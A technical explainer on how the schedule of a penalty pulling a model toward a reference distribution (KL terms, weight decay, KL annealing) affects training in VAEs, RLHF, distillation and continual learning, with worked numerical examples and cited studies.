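# Scheduling the strength of pulls toward a reference distribution during training

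## What a pull toward a reference is and what a schedule changes

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. Many training methods add a second term to the loss, a penalty that grows as the network moves away from some point of comparison. That point may be a simple prior distribution, an earlier version of the same network, a larger network, or the parameters that solved a previous task. It is the reference, and the methods share a common form:

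total loss = task loss + β × divergence between model and reference

The number β is the strength of the pull. At β = 0 only the task counts, and as β grows without limit the model stays at the reference. Practitioners often change β during training, and the rule that sets it at each step is the schedule. A schedule changes the path training takes, but it is harder to say whether it also changes the final model.

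### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ∥ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It weights each outcome by P, so swapping the two can change the result. Suppose a reference gives three outcomes probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With the model first, the divergence is about 0.26. With the reference first, it is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to an outcome that has probability 0.1 under the reference.

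Reverse KL puts the trained model first and forward KL puts the reference first. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that forward KL penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, while reverse KL discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference. People call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. These labels can mislead. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from human feedback, Lambert reports experiments in which reinforcement learning, the mode-seeking method, forgot less than supervised training did. He points out that the usual intuition that mode-covering training should forget less assumes a model with a single peak, and language models have many.

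### The common form in four settings

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into a distribution q(z|x) over codes z, and a decoder, which reconstructs x from a code. Its reference is a prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution:

loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + β KL( q(z|x) ∥ p(z) )

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced this loss with β = 1, where its negative is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. They interpreted the KL term as a regularizer that keeps the encoder near the prior. This term is a reverse KL because the encoder comes first in the divergence. The later β-VAE lets β vary, and *Disentangling Action Sequences* (2020) reports that when β is high, the code carries less information and the reconstructions become ambiguous.

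Reinforcement learning on a language model treats the model as a policy π that produces a response y and receives a reward r(y). The reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

loss = −E[r(y)] + β KL( π ∥ π_ref )

This is reverse KL again. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over the responses that tie for the top, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

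In distillation a student network learns from a teacher, and the weight usually goes by the name α:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the correct labels + α × cross-entropy with the teacher

Cross-entropy with the teacher equals KL(teacher ∥ student) plus a constant, so classical distillation uses forward KL, with α/(1 − α) in the role of β. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) proposed this weighted average, with teacher probabilities softened by a temperature, and got its best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that when the temperature is 1, the whole loss amounts to fitting one target, a blend of label and teacher. Changing α then changes the target the student is trained to match.

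Newer practice with language models often reverses the order. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores them. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives reverse KL as the default objective, with no separate task loss, so the pull toward the teacher is the whole training objective. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the gradients for both directions. Under forward KL, the gradient on the student's score for a token is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Under reverse KL, the whole gradient has the student's probability for that token as a factor, so a token the student almost never produces gets almost no correction, even when the teacher strongly favours it.

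Continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, places the reference in parameter space. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their method elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns task B, the loss is

loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where θ*_A holds the parameters that solved task A, and F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much parameter i matters to A. The authors picture a spring on each parameter, stiffer where the parameter matters more. The formula contains no KL term, but it is close to one. A small change Δ in the parameters shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, and *An information upper bound for probability sensitivity* (2022) shows that the approximation holds in either order. So the question of direction,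 which matters a good deal in distillation, nearly disappears here as long as the parameters stay close to their old values. (Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of F, a further approximation.)

### The tilted reference

In the reinforcement-learning setting the best policy has an exact formula. The objective to maximize is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

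J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ∥ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10* of the course that goes with his book. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states equivalently that any policy falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*.

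Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Reference | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.600 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 2.217 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 5.460 | 0.66 |
| Sum (Z) | 1.0 | | 2.154 | 1.00 | 8.277 | 1.00 |

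Each weight is the reference probability times exp(r/β). At β = 1, the reference keeps B more probable than C, although C has twice the reward. Halving β squares each exponential factor, which raises C's probability to two thirds. Average reward rises from 0.5 under the reference to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the divergence from the reference rises from 0 to 0.30 and then 1.06. A response with zero reference probability would stay at zero for every positive β.

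Maximizing reward minus β times KL gives the same policy as maximizing reward under a cap on KL, where β is the Lagrange multiplier that makes the cap bind. In the example, β = 1 corresponds to a cap of 0.30 and β = 0.5 to a cap of 1.06. The cap limits how far the policy can move from the reference but doesn't change the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty likewise limits the damage a flawed reward model can do without fixing the model.

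The exponential form is specific to reverse KL. For forward KL, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an optimum of β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With the same reference and rewards as before, and β still at 1, responses A, B and C get probabilities of about 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, so C is now well ahead and B has dropped below A. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reverse KL did better than forward KL on mathematics with a small Qwen model, and the authors suspect that forward KL kept the outputs more random than the task needed.

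Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the tilted form follows from the objective and does not depend on the algorithm that optimizes it. This assumes that the algorithm follows the gradient of the written objective, and some popular ones do not. Software estimates KL from sampled responses, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what several common implementations compute. The simplest estimator, the log-ratio of model to reference probability, gives the correct gradient when it is subtracted from the reward. If it is placed directly in the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise to training but no penalty. The widely used GRPO algorithm puts a different estimator in the loss, and the resulting gradient resembles that of a token-by-token forward KL.

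Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The misplaced log-ratio made training unstable at several values of β, and the versions with correct gradients beat GRPO's version on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This also matters for schedules, because annealing β on a term whose gradient averages to zero changes only the amount of noise.

### Kinds of schedule

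The simplest schedule is a constant β. A rising schedule starts with a weak pull and strengthens it. This is common in variational autoencoders, where a strong early pull can cause posterior collapse, in which the code matches the prior and carries no information about the input. A falling schedule starts with a strong pull and weakens it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an algorithm for two-player games that matches a standard game solver on small games when its pull toward random play anneals to zero. A cyclical schedule repeatedly raises β and lowers it again.

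All of these fix the curve before training starts. A feedback-driven schedule instead adjusts β during training. A controller measures the current divergence, raises β when the model has drifted past a target, and lowers β when it has drifted too little. β then depends on the run, so two runs with the same controller settings can end with different strengths and therefore different final objectives.

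A designer can also schedule the amount of divergence directly. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) penalizes the gap between the KL term and a target C, rather than the KL term itself. It raises C gradually from zero while keeping the multiplier on the gap large and constant. In the worked example, this corresponds to changing the cap instead of the multiplier, which is what an ordinary schedule changes.

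A training run can change the reference, β, or both. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the reference is a running average of the policy being trained. Other methods use a reference reset, which occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. In both cases, the objective changes during training even if β is constant, because the reference changes.

### Trust regions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also limit how far the policy may move from the last policy in one update, keeping it within a neighbourhood called a trust region. The penalty used for this can have the same form as a reference pull, KL(π ∥ q) for some distribution q, and the literature sometimes doesn't distinguish them. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for instance, defines a trust region as a penalty toward a "fixed reference policy" but gives the policy from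 the previous update as the typical choice.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study an algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, that has both terms side by side. Each new policy maximizes

E[q] − α KL(π ∥ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ∥ π_t)

where q is the estimated value of each action, ρ is a reference (the "magnet") and π_t is the last policy. The solution is proportional to [π_t ρ^(αη) exp(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)). If q stays constant, setting the new policy equal to the old one gives the point where the updates stop, and it is ρ exp(q/α), normalized. That is the tilted reference, with α as the strength. The step size η has dropped out. It governs how fast the policy gets there and has no say in where it ends.

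Without the magnet (α = 0), the policy settles only when one response has all the probability. In the three-response example, starting from the reference with η = 1, the first update gives 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 and the second gives 0.07, 0.27, 0.66. The third puts 0.86 on response C, and later updates continue toward certainty. With α = 1, the policy moves from the same starting point to 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 and eventually settles at 0.28, 0.38, 0.34. A trust region slows the policy's movement but doesn't limit the total distance it can move.

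In games, where the values shift as the opponent learns, the theory covers less. With a fixed uniform magnet and a constant α above zero, magnetic mirror descent converges to an equilibrium that an opponent can still exploit to some degree, which is a reason to weaken the magnet over time. *NashDreamer* (September 2026) reports that its authors know of no convergence results for annealing the magnet's strength or for switching the magnet.

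Distinguishing the two also helps in reading recent work on language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits divergence from the policy that generated the training data. Lambert describes a wider shift in 2026 toward such controls and away from penalties on distance from the original model. A recipe with no reference penalty may therefore still contain a KL limit, and if it schedules a coefficient, that coefficient may control only step size.

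### What a model ends up optimizing

This phrase has at least three meanings, and a change of schedule can affect them differently. It can mean the final objective, which is the loss at the last step, with the last β and the last reference. It can mean the whole sequence of objectives the model trained on. It can also mean the objective that the finished model's behaviour best fits.

Suppose β stays at 1 for most of a run on the three responses, then drops to 0.5 near the end, and training stops when the policy gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48. The final objective has β = 0.5, but these probabilities match the tilted reference for β = 0.7, a strength that no training step used.

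Solving the tilted-reference formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant, so any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward. For example, the policy 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 fits rewards 0, 1, 2 at β = 0.5 and rewards 0, 2, 4 at β = 1 equally well. Fitting an objective to behaviour is therefore informative only when something, such as the reward, is fixed in advance, or when the fitted objective is tested on how well it predicts behaviour on new prompts.

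Distance from the reference is not a substitute for such a fit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a comparison between models trained with a KL penalty and models trained without one but stopped early at the same divergence from the reference. The penalized models scored higher on the proxy reward, which was used in training, but no higher on the gold reward, a better measure held back to judge the result. The paper infers that the two procedures produced different policies, even though both were equally far from the reference.

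A schedule effect is any difference between the final models of two runs that use the same data and number of steps and finish with the same β and reference, when one run holds β constant and the other reaches its final value by a different path. If a model could represent every distribution and training always ran to completion, there would be no schedule effect in the three-response example, because both runs would end at the same tilted reference. Korbak and colleagues separate defining a target distribution from approximating it. In their terms, the final β and reference define the target, and the earlier part of the schedule can affect only how the model approximates it. Real networks approximate imperfectly and real training stops early, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

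## When the schedule can affect the final model

### Why a convex problem forgets its schedule

Consider a single parameter θ with a quadratic task loss and a quadratic pull toward a reference value:

loss = ½ a (θ − θ_task)² + ½ β (θ − θ_ref)²

The minimum is the weighted average (a θ_task + β θ_ref)/(a + β). Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, approaches it exponentially at rate a + β. Let a = 1, θ_task = 1 and θ_ref = 0. If β = 1 in the last phase of training, the minimum in that phase is at 0.5. A run that enters the phase after a long period with β = 0 starts at 1, and a run that enters after a long period with β = 9 starts at 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 0.9 to 0.12 after one unit of time and to about 0.00004 after five. The earlier schedule affects only where the last phase starts, and a long enough last phase removes nearly all of that difference.

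The same argument holds for any number of parameters. If the final loss curves upward by at least m in every direction, the distance between two runs that follow its gradient shrinks at least as fast as exp(−mt), wherever they started. Strict convexity alone guarantees no minimum speed, but it still rules out a second minimum.

*Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that the KL-penalized reinforcement learning objective is strictly concave in the policy for every β above zero, so the tilted reference is its only optimum. This concavity is in the policy's probabilities, but training adjusts a network's weights. As a function of the weights, the objective can have many peaks and plateaus, so training may not find the best policy even though it is unique.

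Forgetting can also be slow. In a direction that the data leave undetermined, a is zero and only the pull acts, so the rate is β and forgetting takes about 1/β. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020, *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*) similarly found that, in image classifiers with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, the number of steps to the best accuracy was proportional to 1/λ. In one of their setups the constant was about 0.0066 with time in epochs (passes through the data), so λ = 0.0001 would need about 66 epochs and λ = 0.00001 about 660. They offer the linear argument as intuition only, because in some of their networks accuracy peaked well before the loss converged.

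### Conditions for a schedule effect

The convex argument fails when the final objective has several optima, when training stops early, or when the model generates its own training data.

When there are several optima, the last phase of training leads each run to one of them, but which one can depend on where that phase starts. The optima may lie in separate valleys or in a single flat region. Reducing the penalty to zero often creates a flat region, because many models may do the task equally well and the penalty no longer distinguishes them.

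If training stops early, the schedule can affect the final model even when there is only one optimum. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and two starting policies, (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). The first is close to the optimum after 100 iterations, while the second moves toward an inferior action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. If two schedules brought a policy to these two points, the resulting models would be very different at step 1,000 and nearly the same much later.

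When a policy learns from responses it samples itself, what it learned earlier affects what it sees next, which creates a feedback loop. If a response has probability 0.1, a batch of 16 samples misses it about 19% of the time; at probability 0.01, the figure is 85%. A penalty estimated from the same samples misses it too, so raising β later does little for a response that has almost disappeared. The feedback loop also makes the effect of a schedule harder to define, because two runs with the same prompts and reward function will train on different responses once their policies differ.

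Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the loop for a policy whose probabilities come from a softmax, π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j), where the θ are adjustable scores called logits. Under gradient flow on expected reward,

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i A_i − π_j A_j

where A_i, the advantage, is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, so of two equally good outcomes the more probable one gains. In a grid task with several equally rewarded peaks, GRPO put most of its probability on one peak, although the training included a bonus for randomness.

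### A worked example with two optima

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. Without a penalty, every policy that never gives the third response is optimal, however it splits its probability between the other two.

If β starts at 1 and falls toward zero slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the tilted reference, the ratio between the first two responses stays at 6 to 1 throughout, because they have the same reward and the factor exp(1/β) multiplies both. Their probabilities approach 6/7 and 1/7.

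Now train with no penalty from the start, again from the reference, by gradient flow on the logits. The average reward is 1 − π3, so both rewarded responses have advantage π3, and

dθ1/dt = π1 π3 and dθ2/dt = π2 π3

Write S for the sum of the exponentials, so that π_i = exp(θ_i)/S. Multiplying each equation by exp(−θ_i) gives π3/S on the right in both cases. The quantities exp(−θ1) and exp(−θ2) therefore fall at the same speed, and their difference never changes:

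exp(−θ1) − exp(−θ2) = 1/0.6 − 1/0.1 = −8.33

The sum of the three logits is also constant, so eliminating the third response requires at least one of the other two logits to grow without limit. θ1 is always the larger of the two, so θ1 must grow without limit. As it does, exp(−θ1) goes to zero and exp(−θ2) goes to 8.33, so exp(θ2) rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. The first response therefore ends with all the probability.

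| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ratio of 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Limit as β falls slowly to 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 6 |
| No penalty, softmax flow, partway | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 21 |
| No penalty, softmax flow, later | 0.977 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 51 |
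| No penalty, softmax flow, limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | unbounded |

Both schedules approach the same final objective, reward alone, and both policies earn the full reward in the limit, but they end as different models. The collapse is slow because the force behind it is proportional to π3, which itself shrinks, so the ratio grows only as the square root of training time. (Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth, which requires an advantage that does not fade.) The collapse would also resume if β reached exactly zero and training continued. At β = 0.1, the tilted reference gives the third response a probability of about 0.00002, so very little force remains, but the policy would eventually collapse if training never stopped.

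The result depends on the optimizer as well. Ordinary gradient flow measures a step by how far the logits move. Natural gradient flow measures it by how much the output distribution changes, and this removes the factor π_i from the equation for the ratio:

d/dt log(π1/π2) = r1 − r2 = 0

With no penalty, the ratio stays at 6 to 1. At time t the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(t r), which is the tilted reference with β = 1/t. The unpenalized trust-region updates of the previous section are the same process in discrete steps. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves the general version for problems with many states. At time t the policy exactly maximizes reward minus 1/t times a KL divergence from the starting policy, and it converges to the optimal policy closest to the start. In this setting, stopping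 at time t therefore gives the same policy as training to convergence with a KL penalty of strength 1/t.

This contradicts the claim in Sinha and colleagues' abstract that collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm. Their theorem assumes ordinary gradient flow on softmax logits, and the natural gradient is a counterexample to the broader claim when rewards are tied. Language models are trained with adaptive optimizers, which follow neither flow exactly, and their weights are shared across prompts, so a change for one prompt also changes the probabilities for others. The example proves that a schedule effect can occur in a very simple model, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a large one.

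### Which optimum a vanishing pull selects

Convex optimization has a theory of this selection, usually called Tikhonov regularization. The method adds a penalty to the loss, equal to ½ ε(t) times the squared distance from zero, and lets ε fall to zero. *A fast continuous time approach for non-smooth convex optimization* (2023) illustrates it with a loss that is zero between −1 and 1 and rises outside. The run stops at 1, the edge of the flat part, without the penalty, but with the vanishing penalty it ends at 0, the optimum nearest the point of attraction. *Damped inertial dynamics with vanishing Tikhonov regularization* (2021) notes that any chosen point can replace zero as the point of attraction.

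Selection requires the pull to fade slowly enough. On the flat part only the pull acts, so gradient flow gives

x(t) = x(0) exp( −∫ ε )

The schedules ε = 1/t and ε = 1/t² both fall to zero, but only the first eventually removes the effect of the starting point. From time 1 onward, the integral of 1/t grows without limit, while the integral of 1/t² is only 1, which leaves 37% of the starting distance permanently. *Accelerated gradient methods with strong convergence to the minimum norm minimizer* (2022) gives a bound for general convex losses that divides the starting error by the same factor, the exponential of the integral. A practical schedule that reaches zero after a finite number of steps has a finite integral, so some effect of the starting point always remains.

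Momentum can change how slowly the pull must fade to determine the limit. Attouch and Chbani (2016), in *Combining fast inertial dynamics for convex optimization with Tikhonov regularization*, recall that with constant friction, the integral of ε must again be infinite. They then study a system whose friction fades over time, a continuous version of Nesterov's accelerated method. For this system, the integral of ε(t)/t must be infinite instead, so even a pull that fades like 1/t vanishes too fast for the theory to identify the limit. A pull that fades like 1/log t is slow enough, but they could prove that it leads to the selected point only in a time-averaged sense.

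The three-response example follows a similar law. Once the third response has almost no probability, the softmax flow shrinks the deviation of log(π1/π2) from log 6 at a rate of 2 π1 π2 β. This rate is about β/4 near a ratio of 6 to 1, but only about β/27 at 51 to 1. A penalty introduced after a partial collapse therefore works much more slowly than the same penalty would have at the start.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) covers the case where a checker marks each response right or wrong. As β goes to zero, the tilted reference approaches the base model conditioned on correctness, which gives wrong responses zero probability and preserves the relative probabilities of correct ones. Among all policies that produce only correct responses, this one is closest to the base model in KL divergence.

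The result assumes that the network can represent the limit. If it can't, Dymetman argues, a small β tends to favour policies concentrated on a few correct answers. His toy example has five responses, three of them correct, and compares two imperfect policies. One is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers as the base model does. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. The concentrated policy's penalized objective minus the other's is the difference in accuracy minus β times the difference in KL divergence from the base model, or 0.05 − 0.78β, so the concentrated policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Lowering β slowly does not prevent this, because the objective at a small β is the same however β reached that value.

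### Critical periods for regularization

Early evidence that timing matters in deep networks came from image classification, where Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, varied when weight decay was active. Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, so it pulls them toward zero rather than pulling the model toward a distribution, and it is only loosely related to the KL penalties discussed so far. Their networks also used batch normalization, a rescaling step that makes the output insensitive to the overall size of the weights, so part of the pull did not change predictions.

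They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Test error was about 5% with weight decay throughout, and still about 5% when they removed it after about 100 epochs, which left no penalty in the loss function at the end of training. When they started weight decay at epoch 50, test error was about 7%, even though the loss function at the end was the same as with weight decay throughout. They also tried applying weight decay for only 50 epochs. Compared with no weight decay, applying it from epoch 0 to 50 raised accuracy by 1.92 points, from 25 to 75 by 1.39, and from 50 to 100 by 0.24.

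Golatkar and colleagues concluded that regularization acts during a critical period early in training, unlike in convex problems, where this early phase is irrelevant. They saved the weights at intervals and projected each run's path onto the two directions of greatest variation. Runs that lost weight decay at epoch 25 or 50 ended in different regions, while those that lost it at epoch 75 or later ended at different points in a similar area. They infer that the early pull steers training into a region with many equally good solutions. Closeness in two directions out of millions is weak evidence that the final weights are close overall, but the paths do rule out the explanation that late changes had no effect because the weights had stopped moving.

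The learning rate makes these results harder to interpret, because the strength of weight decay in each step is proportional to it. The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so 78% of the total pull came in the first 50 epochs and 95% in the first 100. The three windows contained about 78%, 37% and 17% of the total, and windows with more of the pull gave larger benefits. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 therefore made the total pull much smaller as well as later. With the paper's settings and 50,000 training images, a weight affected only by decay would have ended training at about a quarter of its epoch-50 value, so the final model would have depended partly on the schedule even in a convex problem. A second learning-rate schedule gave similar results, but it also concentrated the pull in the early epochs. A test at a constant learning rate was inconclusive because error was almost twice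 as high.

Dose cannot be the whole explanation, because data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images) worked about equally well in most windows under the same learning rate. Not all such methods act early, either. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports a late effect for a method that seeks flat regions of the loss.

Adjusting weight decay in response to feedback has also had mixed results. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari started with a strong penalty and divided it by ten whenever the training loss or error rose. This beat the best constant strength, but the advantage disappeared when the learning rate also followed a schedule.

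### Weight decay in language models

Work on language models suggests why weight decay and the learning rate are so hard to separate. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. A step of fixed length turns a small weight matrix further than a large one, so weight decay raises the effective rate by shrinking the weights. They trained one model with weight decay and one without, adjusting the second model's learning rate to match the first's effective rate. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 produced by changing only the random seed in one of their standard configurations. On this account, weight decay behaves much like a learning-rate schedule, and its pull toward zero matters mostly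 because it raises the effective learning rate.

Golatkar and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and found it incomplete, because a higher effective rate helped only when it came early.

The closest follow-up in language models is *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which compared a run that had weight decay for a limited window with one that never had it. Both runs used the same data and number of steps and finished with no weight decay, so any difference between them is strictly an effect of the schedule. The models had 162 million to 3.4 billion parameters and were trained with Muon, a recent optimizer that keeps the size of its updates roughly constant.

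A weight-decay window covering the first 10% of training lowered the final loss at every size. The same window starting at 60% of training raised it in all three sizes tested, up to 1.4 billion parameters. In one set of runs at 162 million parameters, windows starting at 0%, 20% and 60% changed the loss by −0.0177, −0.0241 and +0.0063, so the 20% start was the best of the three. The learning rate was constant during all these windows, which removes the main weakness of the 2019 design. Unlike in the earlier results, late weight decay raised the final loss, and early weight decay beat the best constant setting instead of only matching it.

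The benefit can take a long time to appear, so comparing runs when the pull is removed can favor the worse schedule. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one run used weight decay for the first 44% of training. When the weight decay was removed, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run trained without it. The run that had used weight decay moved ahead only after 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower.

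To find what produced the effect, Arefin and colleagues rescaled the untreated model's weight matrices at the end of the window to the sizes in the treated model, keeping their directions. After further training, this recovered 96% of the benefit at 162 million parameters and 91% at 405 million. Rescaling the treated model's matrices to the untreated sizes removed 97% of the benefit in the smaller model and 71% in the larger. Most of the schedule's lasting effect therefore came through the size of the weights, which fits the account by Liu and colleagues. A KL penalty has no comparable tendency to shrink weights, so these results give only weak reason to expect a critical period in the pull toward an earlier policy or a teacher.

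The results also depend on the training setup. With the common optimizer AdamW, an early window helped at 162 million parameters but raised the loss by 0.0109 at 405 million, though the AdamW runs also differed in learning rate and warmup. Most configurations had a single run. The main comparison at 162 million had five runs, which improved by 0.0172 on average, and three runs at 405 million improved by about 0.025 each.

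## Raising the prior penalty in variational autoencoders

The usual schedule for a variational autoencoder starts the pull toward the prior at or near zero and raises it to full strength early in training. Researchers use this schedule, called KL annealing or warm-up, to prevent posterior collapse. Whether it changes the final model or only the speed of training depends largely on how well the decoder can model the data without the latent code.

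### Reconstruction, prior and information

For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a variance σ_j² for every coordinate j of the code. Training draws a code z from that normal distribution and passes it to the decoder, which assigns a probability to x. The reconstruction term is minus the logarithm of this probability. When the prior is a standard normal distribution, the prior term is

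KL( q(z|x) ∥ p(z) ) = ½ Σ ( μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − ln σ_j² )

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term, while one with mean 1 and variance 0.5 adds about 0.60 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A code can carry information about x only if its distribution varies from input to input. It then cannot match the prior for every input, so a code that carries information always has a positive average KL.

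Averaged over the data, the prior term splits into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ∥ p(z) )

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and code, or how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input. The distribution q(z) pools the codes of all inputs, and the last part measures how far q(z) is from the prior. The KL term can therefore be large even when the code carries little information about the input, because q(z) fits the prior poorly.

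Fu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule*, use this split to study the effect of β. Their result is a lower bound on the loss, and it becomes exact for a decoder flexible enough to match the true distribution of x given z. The average reconstruction term is then H(x) − I(x; z), where H(x) is the entropy of the data, and the whole loss is

loss = H(x) + (β − 1) I(x; z) + β KL( q(z) ∥ p(z) )

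More information in the code lowers the loss when β is below 1, raises it when β is above 1, and has no effect at β = 1, the standard setting. At β = 1, a code that carries no information has the same loss as one that carries a great deal, provided that the pooled codes fit the prior. The final objective then has many equally good optima, which is one of the conditions under which an earlier part of the schedule can determine where training ends.

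The tie occurs only if the decoder can model the data well without the code. If the decoder has to predict every pixel from the code alone, an empty code gives poor reconstructions, so the loss is clearly lower when the code carries information.

### How a strong decoder leads to collapse

Text decoders are usually autoregressive. They predict each word from the code and all the earlier words, which come from the true sentence during training. Fu and colleagues describe the code and the earlier words as two paths from the input to its reconstruction. At the start of training the encoder is random, so its codes are noise and only the earlier words help. If β is already 1, the prior term pushes every code toward the prior before the decoder has learned to use it. The decoder learns to predict from the earlier words alone, and after that an informative code only adds to the loss.

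He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, trace the problem to an encoder that learns too slowly. At β = 1, the negative of the loss equals

log p(x) − KL( q(z|x) ∥ p(z|x) )

where p(z|x) is the decoder's own posterior, the distribution of codes that the decoder and the prior together imply for x. They trained a small model with a one-dimensional code on artificial sequences and tracked 500 of them. The means of the decoder's posterior spread out early, so the decoder had begun to use the code. The encoder's means stayed near zero. This mismatch adds to the loss, and training removed it by making the decoder's posterior return to the prior. He and colleagues call the result a local optimum: gradient training makes no further progress from there, even where better models exist.

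Their remedy keeps β at 1 throughout. Before each decoder update, they update the encoder until it nearly converges, which takes roughly 30 to 100 steps. They return to ordinary training once the mutual information stops rising, usually within five epochs. On Yelp reviews, ordinary training ended with a KL of 0.0 and a negative log-likelihood of 358.3 (lower is better), while training the encoder first ended with 3.4 and 356.9. Both runs used the same objective at every step, so the difference in results came only from the path training took. Raising the encoder's learning rate to two, four or six times the decoder's did not prevent collapse, and from eight times upward training became unstable.

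The solutions are also close in quality, as expected from the formula for a flexible decoder. On Yahoo text, a plain language model with no latent code scored 328.0, and the model whose encoder was trained first scored 328.2 with a KL of 5.6.

### Linear warm-up

Bowman and colleagues introduced the warm-up for sentence models in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), and Sønderby and colleagues used it in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016). In its linear form, with a warm-up of s steps, the strength at step t is

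β_t = min(1, t/s)

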